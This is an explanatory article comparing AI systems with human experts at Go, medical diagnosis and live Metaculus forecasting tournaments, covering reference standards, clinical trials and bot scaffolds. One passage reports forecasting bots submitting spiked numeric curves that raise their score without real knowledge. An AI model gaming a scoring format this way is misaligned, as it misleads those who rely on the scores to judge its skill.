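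The version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days was a much stronger player than the three-day version, but it was no better at predicting who would win games between human professionals. Its error was 0.180, compared with 0.177 for the three-day version. Professionals make mistakes later in the game that may be impossible to foresee from the board. The program may also have learned how its own games end, which is not quite the same as learning how human games end.

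### Human players have improved too

Professional Go players have improved since AlphaGo. In 2023, Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using a modern program to rate each one. The quality of the moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also tried new moves more often, and these were more likely than before to be good. Some of the improvement may come from memorising openings that the programs often play, which would score well because a program rated the moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) argues that people have also learned from AI how to handle complicated positions.

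The best human Go player is still well behind AI. In July 2026, the world number one, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, which let him start about 18 points ahead. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had to make each move within 20 seconds. The Chinese news site Guancha reports in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) that he won 2–1, although many in the Go world had thought even one win would be a success. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and without earlier matches under the same conditions, we can't tell whether it has narrowed since 2016.

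## Medical diagnosis, and who decides the right answer

Unlike a game of Go, a medical study needs a reference standard to establish the right answer. If that standard is an expert panel's verdict, no model can score higher than the panel, because every disagreement counts as the model's mistake.

In the following invented example, six patients have a shadow on a lung scan. A panel, a doctor and a model each judge the scans, and biopsies later show which shadows were cancer.

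| Patient | Panel | Doctor | Model | Biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer | Cancer |
| 2 | Harmless | Harmless | Cancer | Cancer |
| 3 | Harmless | Harmless | Cancer | Cancer |
| 4 | Cancer | Cancer | Harmless | Harmless |
| 5 | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless | Harmless |
| 6 | Harmless | Cancer | Cancer | Harmless |
| Correct according to the panel | 6 | 5 | 2 | – |
| Correct according to the biopsies | 3 | 2 | 5 | – |

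The doctor beats the model five to two when the panel's verdict is the reference standard, but the model wins by the same score when the biopsies are the standard. The doctor does well when judged by the panel's verdict because she makes the same mistakes as the panel.

### Biopsies, follow-up and other tests

A biopsy shows whether a patient has cancer, but doctors usually decide who gets one. Suppose ten women in a screening programme have breast cancer. The radiologists catch seven of them and a model also catches seven, but only five women are in both groups. If researchers count only the cancers that the radiologists sent for biopsy, the radiologists found seven out of seven and the model found five out of seven. This is the selective-labels problem that also affects studies of bail.

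Researchers can reduce the problem by following everyone for a few years. A cancer that appears after a normal mammogram and before the next screening is called an interval cancer. Studies usually count it as missed, which can be unfair to the reader of the scan. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw no sign of cancer in 69% of them, even in hindsight. Some of those tumours may have grown after the scan. Others may have left traces that people can't recognise, and a better reader of the same scan could detect only those.

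A model might also give a woman a high risk score for the wrong reason. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues therefore had two experienced radiologists check whether an AI system had marked the right place on the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers (*Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, 2021).

The cleanest reference standard is a separate measurement that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the scan, such as a blood test or an ultrasound of the heart. It can also provide the labels for training a model.

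### Reading scans

In 2019, the evidence suggested that AI models and health-care professionals were about equally accurate at detecting disease from medical images. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases from medical imaging* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) covers 82 studies that compared the two. Only 14 tested both on the same images, from outside the data used to build the model. In those 14, the models had a pooled sensitivity of 87.0% and a specificity of 92.5%, compared with 86.4% and 90.5% for the professionals. These differences were well within the margin of error. Only four studies gave the professionals the extra clinical information they would normally have, so even the fairer comparisons mostly tested doctors under unusual conditions.

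*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) used a better reference standard. It counted a woman as having cancer if a biopsy confirmed it within 39 months of her mammogram in Britain or 27 months in the United States. Compared with the original readings, Google's system reduced missed cancers by 2.7 percentage points in Britain and 9.4 in the United States, and false alarms by 1.2 and 5.7 points. In a separate test on 500 American cases, the system had an AUC of 0.740, while six radiologists averaged 0.625. Both figures are low, partly because the follow-up period included cancers that were hard or impossible to see at the time of the mammogram.

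Progress since then may have slowed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial system on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers radiologists had detected at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score stayed at about 45%. The newer version's AUC was 0.928, and three other systems tested on data from the same programme scored between 0.921 and 0.928. The researchers suggest that AI working alone may have reached a plateau.

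If so, the limit applies to what a model can learn from a mammogram, and radiologists aren't necessarily at the same limit. The systems may also share weaknesses because their developers trained them in similar ways.

### Information that doctors can't read

Some models make predictions from medical images that doctors can't. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained a model on photographs of the back of the eye from about 284,000 patients. It could tell men from women with an AUC of 0.97 and estimate age to within about three years on average. Eye doctors had no known way to tell a patient's sex from such a photograph. Doctors don't need a retinal photograph to learn a patient's sex, but the result showed that the images contain information experts had never learned to use.

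The same approach works for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia et al., 2019) trained a model on the ECGs of about 45,000 patients, using ultrasound measurements of how strongly their hearts pumped as the correct answers instead of cardiologists' opinions of the ECGs. On 52,870 other patients, the model detected weak pumping with an AUC of 0.93.

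Among patients whose ultrasound was normal, those the model had flagged were about four times as likely to develop a weak heart later as those it had not. These false alarms counted as errors on the day of the test, but with longer follow-up, some would have counted as early warnings.

*Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao et al., 2021) then tested the model in a randomised trial that gave its results to some primary care teams and not to others. Among 22,641 patients, doctors diagnosed a weak heart in 2.1% of those whose teams received the results and 1.6% of the rest.

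A later study, *Detecting structural heart disease from electrocardiograms using AI* (Poterucha et al., 2025), compared 13 cardiologists with a similar model at judging from ECGs whether patients had a structural heart problem. The cardiologists were right 64% of the time and the model 77%, again with ultrasound as the reference standard. Cardiologists don't normally use an ECG to answer this question, because they can order an ultrasound. The model was better at extracting information from the ECG, which is most useful when nobody would otherwise have ordered an ultrasound.

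Mammograms also seem to contain information that radiologists miss. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish trial of women whose mammograms radiologists had read as normal. An AI system scored these mammograms, and women with scores in the top 6.9% could join the trial. The trial offered half of them an MRI scan, which is more sensitive than a mammogram. The 559 scans found 36 cancers, or 64 per 1,000 scans. An earlier trial that chose women by breast density found about 16 per 1,000.

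MRI scans showed that the AI was right about those 36 women, all of whom would count as false alarms if the radiologists' verdict were taken as correct. Most of the women the AI selected had no detectable cancer, so its score is better at finding a high-risk group than at diagnosing individuals.

### Microsoft's simulated panel

Since 2024, the most striking claims have been about language models that work from written case histories. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested Microsoft's MAI-DxO on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes unusual cases to teach doctors. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests. A language model with the full case file gives the answers. If the original doctors never ran a requested test, this model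 invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was a bad idea.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five members of a medical panel. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one watches costs and one checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, suspected an antibiotic, ordered expensive scans and got the diagnosis wrong after spending $3,431. The simulated panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and got the diagnosis right for $795.

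MAI-DxO was right in 80% of cases at its economical setting and 85.5% at its most accurate. o3 alone scored 78.6%, so the panel added 1.4 percentage points at the first setting and 6.9 at the second. The panel's main benefit was that it needed fewer tests.

The 21 doctors, all generalists from the United States and Britain, averaged 20%, and the best of them scored 41%. They had a median of 12 years' experience but could not use search engines, reference works or AI. Nori and colleagues banned these because the cases are online and the doctors could have looked up the answers. The ban also made the comparison unfair, since doctors in practice consult books and colleagues about puzzling cases.

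The version that appeared in *Science* in October 2026 partly answered this objection. ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports the results for doctors who could consult reference materials and for a new set of 325 emergency department records:

| Cases | Doctors' conditions | Doctors | MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 2025 version | No search or reference works | 20% | 80–85.5% |
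| Journal cases, 2026 version | Reference materials allowed | 36% | 83% |
| Emergency department records, 2026 version | Generalists | 47% | 80% |

In the 2026 version, the doctors' lowest score on the journal cases was 22% (Yesil, 2026, *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*). Reference materials therefore seem to help a good deal, but most of the gap remains. The gap is smaller on the emergency records, which were not selected for being puzzling.

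The remaining objection is that the doctors were not specialists working together, as Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out. A generalist who suspected a rare cancer would normally refer the patient to an oncologist. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or with a whole hospital. MAI-DxO has clearly beaten individual generalists, but nobody has shown that it would beat a team of specialists.

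The journal cases also included no healthy patients. A system that always suspects a serious disease would not be penalized on these cases, but it would cause many false alarms in a family doctor's practice. Nori and colleagues therefore could not measure how often MAI-DxO raises false alarms.

The grading is probably a smaller problem. Another language model compared each answer with the published diagnosis and accepted it if it would have led to largely the same treatment. Doctors who checked 112 of these grades disagreed with five, and in four of the five they thought the model had been too strict.

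### Emergency patients in Boston

In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model on real hospital records. They randomly selected patients whom a Boston emergency department had admitted. Two doctors read each patient's complete record, including later visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. The model and two other experienced doctors then saw only the information available at three earlier points, starting with the nurse's first assessment. Each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

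The two doctors who had set the right answers also graded the lists, without knowing who had written them. They tried to guess, but about 84% of the time they said they couldn't tell.

The final version, which *Science* published in April 2026, covers 76 patients. At the first assessment, o1 listed the exact diagnosis or something very close for 67.1% of them, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two doctors, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). With more information, the model reached 82% and the doctors 70 to 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, according to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*.

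In one case, a patient with a blood clot in the lungs was getting worse, and the doctors thought the blood thinners were failing. The model's diagnosis was lung inflammation from the patient's lupus, which the hospital eventually found to be the cause. If the hospital had never reconsidered, its record would have kept the wrong diagnosis, and the model's correct one would have counted as wrong.

These cases are a better test than the journal's because nobody chose them for their difficulty or tidied them up. But both doctors were internists working from paperwork, so the study did not compare the model with the emergency doctors who saw the patients. Arjun Manrai, one of its senior authors, stresses in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that doctors must also listen to patients and interpret images. The hospital admitted all the patients,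 so the study did not test decisions about whom to send home.

Brodeur and colleagues also compared an early version of o1 with hundreds of doctors from previous studies. On six cases that had never been public, the model had a median score of 97%, compared with 74% for doctors using ordinary resources. The estimated difference was 20 points, with an uncertainty range from just below zero to 41. Adding more doctors would hardly have narrowed that range, because there were only six cases.

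Another of their experiments is closer to forecasting. In an earlier study, 553 doctors, nurses and physician assistants had estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before and after a test result. Although the early o1 was much better than the older GPT-4 at naming diseases, the two models gave similar probability estimates, and o1 came noticeably closer to the scientific figures in only one of the five cases.

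### From patient actors to a real clinic

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients itself, so its accuracy depends on asking good questions. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024) reports a test in which trained actors played patients in 149 scenarios. Each actor consulted AMIE and a primary care doctor in random order, without knowing which was which. AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'.

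All the consultations took place by text chat. Language models are built for this, but few doctors work that way, and the doctors in the study could not see or examine the patient. The researchers say the study does not represent usual practice.

AMIE has since interviewed 98 patients at a real primary care clinic while doctors watched every chat. The study appeared in *The Lancet* in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The doctors never had to stop a chat under the preset safety rules, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

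*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans were of similar overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors. The result is more impressive because AMIE worked only from the text chat, without access to medical records. But the study was a first test of safety and feasibility at one hospital, funded by Google's parent company, and 98 patients are too few to establish that AMIE performs as well as doctors. AMIE did better than doctors in the actor study, and the contrast suggests that some of that lead came from taking away the doctors' usual sources of information.

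### Doctors who can ask the model

Doctors who used GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-4 alone in Goh and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024). Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 along with their normal resources. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

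The table compares this trial with three others. The first two rows give median scores, and the third gives averages. The last row shows how often the right diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions.

| Task | Doctors with ordinary resources | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions with GPT-4 | 34% | 41% | 42% |
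| Diagnosis with a purpose-built version of GPT-4 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Difficult journal cases with a Google model | 44% | 52% | 59% |

The second row comes from *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025), a trial by many of the same researchers. In this trial, the model clearly helped doctors, and those who used it did about as well as the model alone.

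The third row shows *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), which changed how doctors used the model. The doctor and the model each gave an opinion, and the model then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when they went first. Neither score differed significantly from the 90% the model scored alone. Goh and colleagues' first result therefore seems to be partly due to the trial's design. Many doctors in that trial had little practice with chatbots, and some probably used GPT-4 like a search engine instead of giving it the whole case.

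The last row is from McDuff and colleagues' *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), where the doctors without the model could use internet searches. In all four comparisons, doctors did better with the model than without it, but there is no sign that doctors using the model did better than the model alone. This resembles the bail study, in which most judges who overruled an algorithm made its predictions worse. Written cases give doctors little chance to improve on the model, because everything relevant is in the text it receives and there is no equivalent of the broken leg.

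Ignoring the model deprives doctors of its help, but relying on it can lead them to repeat its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) put deliberate errors into the model's advice on three of six cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, but those who received the flawed advice scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received sound advice.

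### Breast screening in Sweden

Studies can compare how accurately AI systems and doctors read the same scans, or how well they reason from written cases whose facts someone else has collected. Only a trial in clinical practice can show whether patients benefit, because a correct answer doesn't help unless a doctor acts on it in time. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials.

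The largest is the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is normal in Sweden. In the other group, an AI system first gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with the AI marking suspicious areas. The radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

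Finding more cancers at screening is not necessarily good. Some would never have caused harm, and treating them does. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, and Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
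| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, or 12% fewer with AI. Plausible results range from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI is therefore unlikely to increase interval cancers by more than 20%, the limit set in advance, but the trial doesn't show that AI reduces them.

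The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is easy to misread. In this trial, sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, according to the expert panel behind *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. This gives

with AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

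without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0%

The second figure differs slightly from the published one because of rounding. If AI had found the extra cancers without reducing interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76) = 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening. AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would not have caused symptoms within two years. Many may be dangerous tumours that the next screening would have found at a worse stage. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up would give better evidence of whether it is.

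MASAI compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who didn't, so it can't show whether AI alone is better than a radiologist. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing this by having two radiologists and an AI system read the same mammograms independently, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, radiologists met to decide whether to call the woman back. In *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, Dembrower and colleagues (2023) reported the results for 55,581 women. The two radiologists' flags led to 250 cancer diagnoses and the AI's flags alone to 246. One radiologist and the AI found 261, and all three found 269. The AI did about as well as two radiologists, and adding it to one radiologist was more useful than adding a second radiologist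 because it caught different cancers.

The benefit also seems to hold outside trials. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers about 460,000 women in Germany. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who didn't, and they didn't call back more women. This is weaker evidence than MASAI because the radiologists chose when to use the AI, though the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

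### Language models in clinics

There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. At Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, an AI tool checks medical workers' notes (Kim, 2026, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*). *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics. Doctors who later read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits where staff had the tool. Patients in those visits were not significantly more likely to report feeling better.

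The doctors' ratings are again an expert panel's opinion. A tool that prompts staff to write fuller notes can make their care look better on paper even if they treat patients the same way. But most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real reduction in errors might hardly change how many feel better.

An accurate tool can also fail because people stop using it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a prospective trial in which emergency doctors used an accurate AI system less and less as their shifts went on, a decline that a study of written cases would not show.

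### Where the evidence conflicts

Sources disagree most about treatment. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) says doctors are still better at weighing treatment options. But in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, the model scored 89% on five cases about treatment and care decisions, while doctors using search engines and other ordinary resources scored 34%.

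The reference standard may explain much of this. Experts had listed the points that a good answer should include, and graders counted how many each answer contained. A model that writes a long, thorough answer will collect more points than a busy doctor who writes down only her decision, so a score of 34% probably doesn't mean that doctors get two-thirds of their treatment decisions wrong. The model's high score does show that it knew what the experts considered important, but not whether it can choose the right treatment for a patient with particular wishes and circumstances.

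Models that do well on written cases can also do much worse when an ordinary person has to describe the problem. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues gave written medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the British public. Language models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who discussed the scenarios with those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people without them. The people using the models often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the answers. The models in that experiment are now old, and AMIE's results suggest that a system designed to ask questions can do much better.

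Human performance is changing too. Professional Go players improved after they began to study with AI, but doctors who perform colonoscopies may be getting worse at finding growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance. Doctors working without AI found such a growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. A heavier workload or different patients could explain part of the fall. If doctors really are losing the skill, an AI system could pull further ahead of unaided doctors without improving.

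## Live forecasting tournaments between people and machines

No model can have learned next month's petrol price in training or found it in a search, and an official figure will later settle who was right. In a written medical case, by contrast, someone already knows the diagnosis, and an AI system may be able to find it online.

A model tested on past events may already have seen the outcomes, so Metaculus distrusts claims of parity with humans based on such tests. In one example, Phan and colleagues reported a Brier score of 0.0934 for an AI system on 177 past questions, slightly better than the human crowd's 0.0952. Without a final recalibration, which the crowd's forecasts did not get, the system scored 0.0999. Some articles the system read may also have been misdated and revealed the answers, and an informal test on other questions did not reproduce the result.

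In a live tournament, both sides can also forecast at the same time, so neither benefits from later news. If a candidate withdraws from an election overnight, anyone who forecasts the next morning will beat everyone who forecast the evening before, regardless of skill.

### How Metaculus compares bots with Pros

In the spring 2026 tournament, for example, Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, from January to April, and gave the bots an hour and a half to answer each one. Ten Pros answered a random sample of the same questions, 99 of which counted towards the result. The Pros had three days for each question, and the bots' window came at the end of that period. Neither side could see the other's forecasts, and only the forecasts standing when a question closed were scored.

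The Pros had more time than the bots and could discuss the questions with each other. But the bots always had the latest news, while a Pro who forecast on the first day and didn't return would have missed two days of news.

Metaculus chose the ten-bot team using questions that the Pros did not answer. For yes-or-no questions, it used the median of each team's forecasts. For multiple-choice questions, it took the median for each option and rescaled the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averaged the members' probability curves.

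### The results since 2024

Metaculus has run this comparison six times. A negative score means that the bots did worse than the Pros.

| Tournament | Bot team's head-to-head score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
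| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −7 to 6 |

The Pros finished ahead every time, but their lead was statistically significant in only three of the first four tournaments and in neither of the last two. For summer 2026, Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, meaning two equally good teams would finish at least 0.26 points apart about 94% of the time. The last interval in the table is calculated from that p-value. It is wider than the spring interval, so the summer score is less precise, though closer to zero. The change between the two seasons could also easily be due to luck (p = 0.784).

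The gap seemed to widen in early 2025, although the intervals overlap so much that it may not have changed. Metaculus suggests two reasons the gap might have widened. The 2024 tournaments had only yes-or-no questions, and the bots struggled with the multiple-choice and numeric questions that Metaculus added in 2025. The Pros had also been practising together, and they said that learning to work as a team and borrowing each other's methods had helped them more than AI tools had.

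The bots were probably improving too. One of Metaculus's own bots, which used GPT-4o throughout, fell from 4th of 55 in the first tournament to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. This is imperfect evidence, because Metaculus changed the bot's news source and prompt slightly, and ranks depend on who else enters.

By spring 2026, the bots had closed most of the gap. The interval for that season doesn't overlap with the one for the second quarter of 2025, so the change is unlikely to be luck. The two teams' forecasts had also become more alike. The published intervals imply that the score on a single question typically varied by about 42 points in the earlier tournament and about 18 in the later one.

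The Pros still did better on 64% of the spring questions, a split that two equal teams would rarely produce. But counting wins is a poor way to compare forecasters because it rewards overconfidence. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the bots forecast 10% while the Pros forecast 5%. The Pros win by about 5 points if the event doesn't happen and lose by 69 if it does. They win 90% of such questions, yet the bots finish about 2 points ahead on average because their probability was right. In the spring tournament, many of the bots' wins were similarly larger than the Pros' wins, so the two sides were nearly level on average.

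### Individual rankings

The Pros look stronger when everyone competes individually. All ten Pros finished above every bot in the second quarter of 2025. Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring 2026 and six in summer, including the top four.

The Pros did better in these rankings partly because the rules let them discuss the questions, so each Pro's forecast already included some of the benefit of being on a team. The bots worked alone and got that benefit only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. This may be why the teams were nearly level in spring even though almost every Pro beat every bot.

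The rankings also add up points over all questions, so a bot falls behind when it crashes or misses a question. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points per question, which would have put it fifth if Metaculus had ranked by average. It finished 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The smaller sample also makes its average less certain, with an interval from 11 to 35.

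### Scores by type of question

The bots improved on every type of question between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026, and in spring they beat the Pros on numeric questions:

| Type of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.51 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.02 |
| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.47 |

These figures come from small samples. The spring comparison had only nine multiple-choice questions, so one or two bad forecasts could account for the whole gap.

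The bots' lead on numeric questions may be due partly to how forecasts are entered rather than to better forecasting. If a question asks how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, the answer must be a whole number. A bot can submit a curve with a spike at each whole number and nothing in between, which raises its score without any knowledge of Airbus. People draw their curves on a screen, where this is hard to do. Metaculus changes the format of such questions when it notices the problem. It also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the range a question allows, which spares bots the penalty for their worst answers. The website stops people from submitting such forecasts too.

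### Why more bots made a worse team

In spring, the top bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew larger, then levelled off at about 50 bots. The summer results were similar, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. On average, that team gave the actual outcomes about 89% as much probability as the Pros did.

A few bad forecasts have little effect on a median, but a majority of them can determine it. If ten good bots forecast 80% and thirty weaker ones forecast 60%, the median is 60%. Metaculus runs many of the weaker bots itself to compare a wide range of models.

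Adding bots also brings less new information than adding people might, because many bots use the same few models and news services and so probably make many of the same errors. Some builders try to reduce this overlap. The highest-placed open-source bot in spring, nostreambot, included xAI's Grok in its group of models because Grok's forecasts tended to differ from the others'.

### How a forecasting bot works

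Metaculus's own bots show that a forecasting bot can be simple. Each one searches once for news about the question and gives the results to a language model with a prompt of about 30 lines. The prompt includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. Following its instructions, the model writes down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer, then gives a probability. The bot repeats this five times and submits a combined forecast.

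The winner in the second quarter of 2025, Panshul42, did more research. It wrote one report on the outside view (how often similar things had happened) and another on the inside view (the details of the case). For a question about whether a government will fall, the first might cover how long governments in that country usually last and the second the current state of the coalition. To write them, the bot searched Google and read web pages in six or seven steps, so it could follow up on what it found. Three models then produced five forecasts, which the bot combined.

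The spring 2026 winner, GreeneiBot2, runs several research services at once. Questions often name the web page that will decide the answer, such as a table of official statistics. GreeneiBot2 takes a screenshot of that page and has a model read it. It then makes several forecasts, checks that they meet the platform's rules and combines them. This description comes from its builder, and nobody has tested which steps made it win.

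### What scaffolds add to the bare model

The program around the model, called a scaffold, used to make little difference. Metaculus's best simple bot came first in the first quarter of 2025 and second in the following quarter. It fell to 14th of 134 in autumn 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026, as other builders' scaffolds began to work better.

In the autumn tournament, the top five bots with scaffolds beat the simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question on the peer score, which compares each forecaster with all the others. Metaculus estimates that the best models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold improves scores by roughly as much as six to twelve months of model progress. This probably overstates the benefit a little, because the top five bots were likely to have had some luck.

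The models themselves may not improve that steadily. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* ranks models that use the same simple prompt. OpenAI's models from o3, the best one in the second quarter of 2025, to the much newer GPT-5.6 score within about a point of each other. Yet the bot team gained almost 19 points on the Pros between that quarter and spring 2026. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from scaffolds, or from newer models being better at using them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is about 4 points ahead of GPT-5.1 on the same list, so bot builders now have a better model than they had in spring.

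It is much less clear which parts of a scaffold help. Metaculus surveys the builders after each tournament and compares their answers with their bots' scores. Among prize winners in autumn 2025, bots that capped their forecasts, for example at 97%, tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.48). So did bots that carefully worked out how often similar events had happened (0.38). Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* found almost no relationship for either practice in spring 2026. The two groups differed slightly, but a reliable effect should have appeared in both.

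The strongest correlations in the spring survey were for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast (0.42), checking similar questions or markets (0.34) and reading whole web pages (0.33). None was statistically significant after Metaculus corrected for testing 33 features.

There is better evidence for two other improvements, longer reasoning and recalibration. In spring, Metaculus ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better at the higher one. GPT-5.1's score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Recalibrating the bots' yes-or-no forecasts from two earlier tournaments improved their Brier score by 0.016.

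Some of the remaining losses come from ordinary software faults, which builders can fix without any advance in AI. A mistake about units lost nostreambot 80 points on a single question, and missing ten questions lost it about 150 more. Another builder lost about $500 in prize money to one bug, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. Bots also sometimes treat an open question as already decided and give a near-certain forecast.

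### The Metaculus Cup

Bots can also enter the Metaculus Cup, which Metaculus (2026) describes as its most popular human tournament, but they can't win prizes. Humans took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, near the end of the summer Cup, a bot called laertes led and AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second that September, as reported by AFP in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) and the Hindustan Times in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). No AI system had won the Cup before.

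This victory got more attention than the comparison with the Pros, but it is weaker evidence because the Cup has only about fifty questions. In the spring comparison with the Pros, GreeneiBot2's average score had a margin of error of 6 points after 94 questions, and with fifty questions it would have been about 8. The top ten forecasters in that comparison were less than 5 points apart, so fifty questions are too few to reliably distinguish the best forecaster from the tenth best.

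With more entrants, luck has a larger effect on the top score. If fifty equally skilled forecasters each had a margin of error of 8 points, the luckiest would typically finish about 9 points per question above the average. The team comparison avoids this problem because Metaculus picks the bots based on their results on separate questions.

When several AI systems finish near the top of a tournament, luck is a less likely explanation than when only one does. But if those systems rely on similar models and news, the same lucky forecast could raise all their scores.

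A bot's rank among all entrants can also overstate its skill, because many people answer only a few questions. One of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd in the spring 2026 Cup, ahead of about 97% of the 1,130 people who entered. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which is below the middle.

### Why de Neufville changed his mind

De Neufville likewise calls the Cup results "exhibition results" and doesn't think they prove that AI systems equal the best humans. But he now thinks the systems are close, which he didn't think a year earlier. He works with Preseen, which gives him a stake in the question but also an unusually close view of how its bot works.

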